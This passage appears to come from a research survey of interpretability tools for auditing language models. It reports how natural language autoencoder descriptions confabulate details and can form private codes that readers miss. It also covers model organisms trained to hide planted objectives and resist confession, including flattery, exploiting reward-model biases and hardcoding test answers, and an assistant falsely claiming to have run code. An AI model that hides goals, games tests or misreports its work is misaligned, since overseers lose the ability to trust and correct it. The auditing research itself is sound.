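A verbalizer or activation oracle should do better than a model that has only the text. It should also report facts that only the target model knows, and fail on facts that only the verbalizer knows. The last two tests require fine-tuning a model on invented facts. This takes more work than shuffling labels, but tests on real-world facts cannot replace them.

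When a description attributes an effect to certain features, the control should be an intervention on other features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labelled group of features with random groups with the same number of features in the same layers. Suppose swapping the features labelled "Texas" for those labelled "California" changes the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, but swapping matched random groups doesn't. Then the number of features altered and their layers can't alone explain the change.

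## Whether a description that reconstructs an activation is also true of it

Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to rebuild activations from descriptions would also make the descriptions true if true descriptions always rebuilt activations best. Several researchers tested this in 2026 and found that NLA descriptions are often right about a text's general subject but usually wrong about its details.

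### False claims in the original study

A confabulation is a specific claim in a description that is false or has no support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, and a judge model split each description into claims and checked them against the passage. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims naming an entity and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were related to the passage. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular set of royal annals that the text did not mention.

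Claims that recurred across descriptions of nearby activations were more often true. The researchers described the activation at each of the last ten tokens of a passage and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim in the final one. Repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, though, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all.

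The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one would expect training to make true claims more common if they help the reconstructor more.

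The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a hidden code, in which the order of the paragraphs or an odd choice of words carries information that a reader would miss. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but these edits also remove information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code. The writing got steadily worse, as one might expect when nothing rewards good writing.

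All these checks test claims about the text. Rereading the passage can't show whether a description is right that the model is suspicious of the user.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor only needs enough information to pick out the right activation. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to make a good guess. If so, the claim about softening bad news doesn't improve the reconstruction, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, wouldn't make the reconstruction worse.

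A false description can score better than a true one. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the true description leads to the guess (0.9, 0.2), which has a squared error of 0.05. If a false description leads to (0.9, 0.1), the squared error is only 0.02, so training favours the false description.

Their other example uses a model that works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model identified Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, the two would score equally. Real activations contain many concepts, so the scores would probably differ somewhat, but the difference would depend on how each phrase changes the reconstructed activation, not on which phrase better explains the answer.

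Some descriptions have arguably passed a causal test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and turned the change into a steering vector, Opus 4.6 chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the activation affects the choice, but not whether it represents a belief about rewards, the task instructions or something else. They may distinguish too sharply between identifying an activation and describing it, because its contents help identify it. If an activation stores a planned rhyme, a description that leaves out the rhyme should reconstruct the activation less accurately. Reconstruction can therefore support claims about what an activation contains, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model uses those contents.

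Šekrst and Geld suggest publishing the two kinds of claim separately and testing a sample of the claims about purpose by intervention. A researcher could edit one such claim and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstructed activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If it does change, the difference between the two activations can serve as a steering vector, and the researcher can check whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. They also suggest treating the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the uncheckable ones. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often.

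### Swapping the meanings of words

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a reconstruction score can't detect a consistent change in what words mean. If we swap "river" and "mountain" in everything a working NLA's verbalizer writes, then swap them back before the reconstructor reads the text, the reconstructor receives exactly what it received before, so every score stays the same. But a person reading the swapped descriptions would think that texts about rivers were about mountains.

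In symbols, let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one relabelling of texts. The altered verbalizer applies V and then σ, and the altered reconstructor undoes σ and then applies R:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

No reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the description correctly. But the proof doesn't show that such a swap is likely. The verbalizer learns ordinary English during the warm start, and a penalty discourages it from drifting from that. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and readability may still be correlated among the NLAs that training actually produces.

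Something similar did happen in the small experiments reported in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026). Dingeto made texts by filling slots in fixed templates, so their content was known exactly, then trained NLAs on a small model's activations. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One code used a slot whose value came later in the text, so the activation could not have contained it. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of false claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The share stayed high for true claims, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

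The paraphrase and translation tests could miss a code like this. If "mountain" stands for rivers, the French "montagne" may work just as well, because the reconstructor is a language model that relates the two words. Exchanging reconstructors is a better test for this kind of code.

### Different information, the same average

A description can also add correct information without earning any reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). As in the released NLAs, the reconstructor's guess must have length 1.

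Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (-1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, -1), and the guess must also have length 1. Without a description, the guess (1, 0) has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2, and every other allowed guess has the same average. The description "horizontal", when true, rules out half the possibilities but doesn't improve the reconstruction. The guess (1, 0) now has errors of 0 and 4, and (0, 1) has errors of 2 and 2, so both still average 2. "Right or up" also rules out half the possibilities, but with it the guess (0.71, 0.71) has an average error of 0.59.

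The difference is that (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to zero, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5). If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible error is

2 − 2‖μ‖.

Adding to a description therefore can't improve the best possible score unless the addition changes μ. The example doesn't show how often additions leave μ unchanged for real activations, which have thousands of dimensions and rarely come in exact opposites.

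### How many claims have support

Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model compared each claim in the description with the source text and labelled it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skipped predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation. A second judge received only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense.

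| Model | Correct answers from the description | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Both columns can be right because false details are often of the right kind. For example, one source text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart, and the description invented three different real names for him. A reader could learn from the description that the text reveals a person's real name, but not what the name is. The judge compared claims with the text, so an unsupported claim could in principle still be true of the activation, for instance if the model had associated the wrong name with the passage.

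To test whether reconstruction depends on a description's specific claims, Dingeto changed one claim at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 salient specific claims were grounded. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the score, while hiding their content words ruined it, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the gist.

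The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control experiment where the activation was known to contain a topic, the test recovered that topic only 28% of the time. A claim can also be true without being grounded, for instance if the rest of the description already implies it. But the activations may be part of the problem. Simple classifiers recovered specific facts from them about a third as well as they recovered the gist. If the verbalizer has learned to include names in its descriptions and an activation doesn't contain one, the verbalizer has to guess.

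Denamganaï tested whether descriptions can distinguish a true account of a conversation from false accounts that are very similar to it. A language model wrote short true accounts of about 95 real conversations for each of two models, then changed one or two claims to make up to eight false versions. Judge models had to pick out the true one. Some lineups contain clues that give the answer away, so Denamganaï also ran the test with descriptions of the wrong conversation and calculated

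gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description).

For example, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give a gain of 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 58–74% when the task was only to match an account to the right conversation. When the task was to distinguish the true account from altered versions, a judge with the NLA description gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The same judge gained 92–100% from the transcript. This is close to the distinction Šekrst and Geld draw, in a case where the answers can be checked.

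Private codes don't explain the low gains. Using Gemma's reconstructor to compare Qwen's descriptions with the accounts worked no worse than using Qwen's own. Gemma's reconstructor had some advantage on Gemma's descriptions, which suggests a partly private code, but it still distinguished the accounts poorly. Other methods were no better. An activation oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, though it received only the general request to describe the text, and the logit lens gave at most 7%.

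A transcript is usually available, so descriptions are most useful for facts that it doesn't contain. Denamganaï tested descriptions on one such fact, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could find this information in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

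### Whether training makes confabulation worse

When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models with the original recipe, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose instead of staying roughly flat. In Zhang and Turner's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy also fell, with the share of true claims dropping from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

Several differences between the studies could explain this:

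- The original NLAs described Claude models, while the retrained ones described open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.
- The original study counted verifiably false claims about the text. Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, so their measure rises when a verbalizer starts adding invented details.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the claims in the original study, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged them for Lek and colleagues.
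- Lek and colleagues measured changes from the end of the warm start, for which a Qwen model had written the summaries. Claude wrote them in the original study. Descriptions that start out more accurate have more room to get worse.

The disagreement is also smaller than it may look. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and a "confabulation index", but half of that index consists of writing defects, which became more common in the original study too. In their reruns, the share of claims that were unsupported and the share of text those claims took up each rose by at most 11 percentage points. Confabulation probably does increase in small open models, but it is harder to say whether it does in large ones because nobody has used the same judge and definition on both.

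### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries used in its warm start. In one experiment, they ended every summary with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to copy it, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its summaries. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words unrelated to the activation took space from words that helped reconstruct it.

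False claims about the passage itself were much harder to remove. In the main experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the passage but false, and Zhang and Turner otherwise trained the NLA as usual:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |

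The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. This is the clearest evidence that FVE, which measures reconstruction, is a poor measure of whether a description is true.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for how a description with false claims can still reconstruct an activation. A few true statements may account for most of the reconstruction, since Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly even when it made up the rest. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of the normal summaries, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67, which supports this explanation. The false claims may also vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. For example, a false story about Portuguese fishing villages could still indicate that the passage is about traditional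 crafts.

These experiments used one small model and only 20,000 documents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so results for larger models may be less discouraging.

### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA to reward information that leaves the average unchanged. Its reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. The verbalizer gets a higher reward if its description makes this easier across a range of noise levels.

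In the example with four activations, suppose the true one is (1, 0). After rescaling, the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), and the noise in each coordinate is typically about 0.6. Without a description, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both likely, so the best guess is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), which moves the best guess to about (0.91, 0). The error falls to 0.01, so the description now earns a reward for its information.

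On the three retrained models, Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims than the ordinary method, with similar classification accuracy:

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted, ordinary NLA | Unsupported or contradicted, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, ordinary NLA | Correct answers, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
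| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Writing defects also fell by a third to a half. But most claims are still unsupported, and the new reward depends no more on truth than the old one did. If a false claim helps remove the noise, training will still encourage it.

### Changing the model that the NLA describes

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During the target model's training, small linear classifiers have to predict chosen facts about the text from its activations, and their errors count towards the loss:

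total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss,

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. This trains the model to keep those facts in a form that is easy to read out.

In the template experiments, descriptions from new NLAs for models trained this way gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. With RECAP, 44% of the words that a verbalizer listed as present in the text were there, compared with 6% without it. Keeping 64 chosen words readable increased the language-modelling loss by about 0.01, within the margin of error, but keeping 512 readable increased it by 0.14 to 0.20.

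A separately trained classifier was more reliable than the verbalizer. Given a true and a false claim about the chosen words, it scored the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto also tested it by inserting false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that a false word would otherwise have caused, but the classifier still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time. Without RECAP, it did no better than chance on this test.

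This protection covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and it disappears within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. It also ensures that the model stores a fact, but not that the model uses it.

### More input and a short period of fact-checking

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, kept the target model, Qwen3-8B, unchanged but gave the verbalizer more input: activations from 28 layers at the chosen token and a learned weighted average of activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the activation at layer 24. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they added 50 steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones.

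The short period of fact-checking substantially increased the share of accurate claims. Its only clear drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations by steering. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For an announcement about a Korean language event at Cornell University, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the one fact-checked throughout training mentioned an academic event, probably at a university. Vague claims are easier to get right, so scoring descriptions only on the accuracy of their claims can favor ones that tell a reader very little.

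Bazzani and Mossing therefore also tested whether descriptions help with auditing. One test used facts that a model might infer but not report: a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with NLA descriptions than with the text itself. This is good evidence that descriptions can provide useful information, although the verbalizer may have drawn some of the conclusions itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the descriptions' advantage may disappear with more capable models.

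The improved NLA beat the ordinary one on most tests, but not at inferring a blogger's age or detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances, and results on CHIVE, a benchmark of such predictions, also suggest this. However, Denamganaï's classifier detected the effect of a hint in the activations of two other models, so at least in those models, the information was present in the activations but missing from the descriptions.

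They also tried to make NLAs practical for long transcripts by describing the average of many neighbouring activations. This works better when the information is spread across many tokens. In models trained to keep a word secret, the word appeared mostly in descriptions of activations at the start of the reply, so averaging over more tokens made it harder to find. When Qwen3-8B had invented the result of a failed task, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage. Training the NLA on averaged activations made it better at describing wide windows.

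### When longer training makes descriptions less useful

Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell on two tests. Descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written, and less likely to mention a plausible method by which Qwen3-8B had solved a maths problem without writing out its reasoning. Scores on other tests, such as finding the secret word, rose for most of training.

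The declines probably occurred because a description has limited space. If the exact wording of a question helps the reconstructor more than the method used to solve the problem does, training will gradually replace the method with the wording. Descriptions from a version of the NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, not far below the NLA's 0.8. Copied text is accurate, but an auditor who has the transcript learns nothing from it.

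## Tests against known answers and against natural behaviour

Researchers have tested in two ways whether descriptions help people learn about a model, which checking each claim separately doesn't show. Some train a model to have a secret and measure whether a tool helps to uncover it. Others take odd behaviour that nobody planted, find its cause by experiment, and measure whether a tool helps to predict the experiment's results. Tools that read activations have often helped to uncover planted secrets but did not help to predict the results of experiments on natural behaviour.

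### Models with planted secrets

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known, hidden behaviour, so that they can test methods for finding it. In an auditing game, investigators try to find the behaviour without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, using techniques that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. A team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Many later studies instead use language-model agents, which can start afresh each time.

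Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on three kinds of model with secrets. One kind gives hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. Another has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The researchers gave the oracle the target model's activations and asked one direct question. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. The oracle also beat the best method based on prompting alone for two of the three kinds of secret.

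Text inversion can't explain how the oracle sometimes identified the secret word, because the word is nowhere in the text. Its training also included no activations from fine-tuned models. However, the oracle got the word wrong about four times out of five.

The researchers also used six models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and an agent used its answers to guess what had changed. The agent scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which meant it identified the subject, such as risky investments, but didn't recognise that anything was wrong with the model. An earlier method scored about the same but needed separate tuning for each task. Higher scores may not have been possible, because most of these models behaved normally outside their subject.

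### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them. One model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B either on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed the behaviour, or on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it.

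They then searched for prompts that made each model confess and rewrote the confessions as harmless answers. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers and others with a procedure called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. According to a blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues, KTO reduced the confession rate from about 51% to 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% in those trained on conversations.

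The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second model wrote many openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. The tool didn't use the target's internals.

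The five tools that do use internals were activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Behaviour planted with | Concealment trained with | Average change in success rate from tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
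| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

These averages understate how well the better tools did, because they include steering meant to make the model honest, which lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Activation oracles were among the strongest of the five. But for the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

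A tool can find the right evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model writes programs that pass a set of tests by including the expected answers. An SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The SAE did help with another model, which was biased against AI regulation. It found features related to AI governance, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with the best prompting tools.

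### An audit with a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their auditing agent the harder task of finding out why a model behaves as it does. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The agent had to establish that the model was knowingly exploiting documented errors in reward models, not just that it favoured chocolate.

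In earlier research, agents succeeded at this task with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained on data without the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA and SAE on general text only. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause through conversation alone, without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of it as an example of "known reward model biases".

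The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, while the SAE did not reliably help in either setting. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, they often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found.

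The comparison with the SAE was uneven, though, because the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained the study. Some of its descriptions may therefore have come from its own knowledge instead of the activation, as happened when Li and colleagues taught a verbalizer invented biographies. Such descriptions would not be faithful to the activation, but that may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the target has learned.

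The researchers also knew which layer to examine, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLA explanations for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to read

A planted behaviour may be much easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. To find the change, a researcher runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and averages the differences between their activations. Suppose the differences at three tokens are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Their average is (2, 0), because the part that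 depends on the text cancels out. Adding a large multiple of this average to the activations often reveals the planted behaviour.

The usual reply to the objection is to mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning, which weakens these traces. General conversations made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for Karvonen and colleagues' word and gender models, and half for the models that gave bad advice.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the training method still matters when the behaviour is equally strong. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They made most of these by fine-tuning a finished model. For a more realistic version, they altered some of OLMo 2's public training data to fit the quirk,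 then repeated a stage of the model's original training with the altered data. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points.

Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens all gave very different results across models with the same quirk. Quirks from the more realistic training were often harder to detect, and quirks learned by imitating another model organism's answers were usually much harder still. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, so it only partly answers the objection.

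These models have only about a billion parameters, and a dangerous goal in a larger model might leave more evidence than a preference for Italian food. Even so, the results make it hard to generalise from success on one model organism to another, let alone to a model with no planted behaviour. This objection applies less to the reward-bias model than to most, because it was trained in several stages, but its central secret still came from documents written to plant it.

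### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour that existing models already show. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Sampling: the target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
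2. Screening: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for recognising the behaviour in any answer.
3. Investigation: an agent makes 10 to 15 different edits to the prompt. The target answers each version 30 times, and another model uses the yes/no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verification: a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

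In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers to the original prompt.

The researchers turn such experiments into claims that an edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They leave out anything in between, because with 30 answers per version, chance alone can easily move a rate by 10 points. Four of the edits to Gemma's prompt show how this works:

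| Edit | Mistakes in 30 answers | Change | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 1 | 83 points | True |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 17 | 30 points | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 22 | 13 points | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 28 | 7 points | False |

The names "max" and "min" seem to have misled Gemma into treating them as the limits of the range. Each investigation supplied at most two true claims and two false ones. The false claims are not easy to dismiss, because each describes an edit the investigating agent thought worth trying. After the researchers removed claims with vague causes, several changes at once or results they could not reproduce, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

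### No improvement over the transcript

A predictor model received the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The researchers scored the estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. These were the results for Gemma:

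| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target either, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. Changing the number of calls or tokens made no clear difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Restoring all the claims they had filtered out didn't change the result.

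One reason is that the descriptions hardly ever connected a cause to its effect. A judge model searched the NLA text for 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, and found a statement that the edited feature caused the change for only 3 of them (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token, instead of just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

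The descriptions did change some answers, mostly towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name was in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and replacing the default stopped the behaviour. The predictor got this right without the NLA. With it, the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter, because the descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers and xQc is one. The descriptions may still have been true of the activation, since Gemma could have represented xQc as a famous streamer and also copied the name from the prompt.

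### Why the two designs disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning adds something to the activations that doesn't belong there. To find a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. But the cause of natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so a description that mentions "max" and "min" gives no new information to someone who has read the code, unless it also shows that those names caused the mistake.

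The two designs also reward different things. In an auditing game, the auditor has to find out what a model is hiding, so a tool can succeed by suggesting a possibility that the auditor then tests. CHIVE supplies the possibility, and the task is to judge whether it is right. Defenders of NLAs could reply that they recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses. To test how useful this is, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which an NLA had suggested why a Claude model behaved oddly, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but the test suggests that a capable model often doesn't need an NLA to think of the right hypothesis. This result doesn't apply to auditing games, where the auditor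 isn't told which behaviour needs explaining.

The results with planted behaviours were also mixed, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. On AuditBench, tools that use internals helped on average only with the group of models that was easiest to audit, and the best tools didn't use internals. Given these results and those of Szablewski and colleagues, unusually readable traces are the best explanation for much of the success in auditing games. A more direct test would be to plant behaviours triggered by ordinary parts of the prompt and score the tools as CHIVE does.

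The missing causes may be absent from the activations, or the tools may be failing to extract them. Denamganaï's results on hints suggest that some are present. If others are absent, researchers will have to trace the computation through the weights.

CHIVE also covers only behaviour that someone can explain by editing a prompt, which doesn't require reading activations. Auditors most want these tools for questions that prompt edits can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The tools' failure on questions that researchers can check suggests they may also fail on those that researchers can't, but doesn't prove it.

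### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues got better results when they used CHIVE's claims as training data. They trained the target model to predict, after giving an answer, whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. They did this with Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The larger model had produced the training data by investigating its own behaviour, so its improvement didn't come from copying a more capable model.

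Both models improved on new investigations, including some based on a different source of prompts. On these, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts. Both models also improved at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, a task they had not practised. The hint might be a user's opinion about a moral dilemma, or a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer.

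A model can match an outside reader without having access to its own internal states. To test for this access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so they seem to have learned general patterns in the target's behaviour. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the results of edits, but misled stronger models because the explanations were specific and confidently worded, though often wrong.

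*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports stronger results from a related method. Its researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an extra role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, but training rewards it only for answers that match the assistant's actual behaviour. The tests included detecting when the assistant had changed a moral judgement to please the user, cheated on a programming task, or claimed to have run code that it had not run. These were the average scores without written reasoning:

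| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
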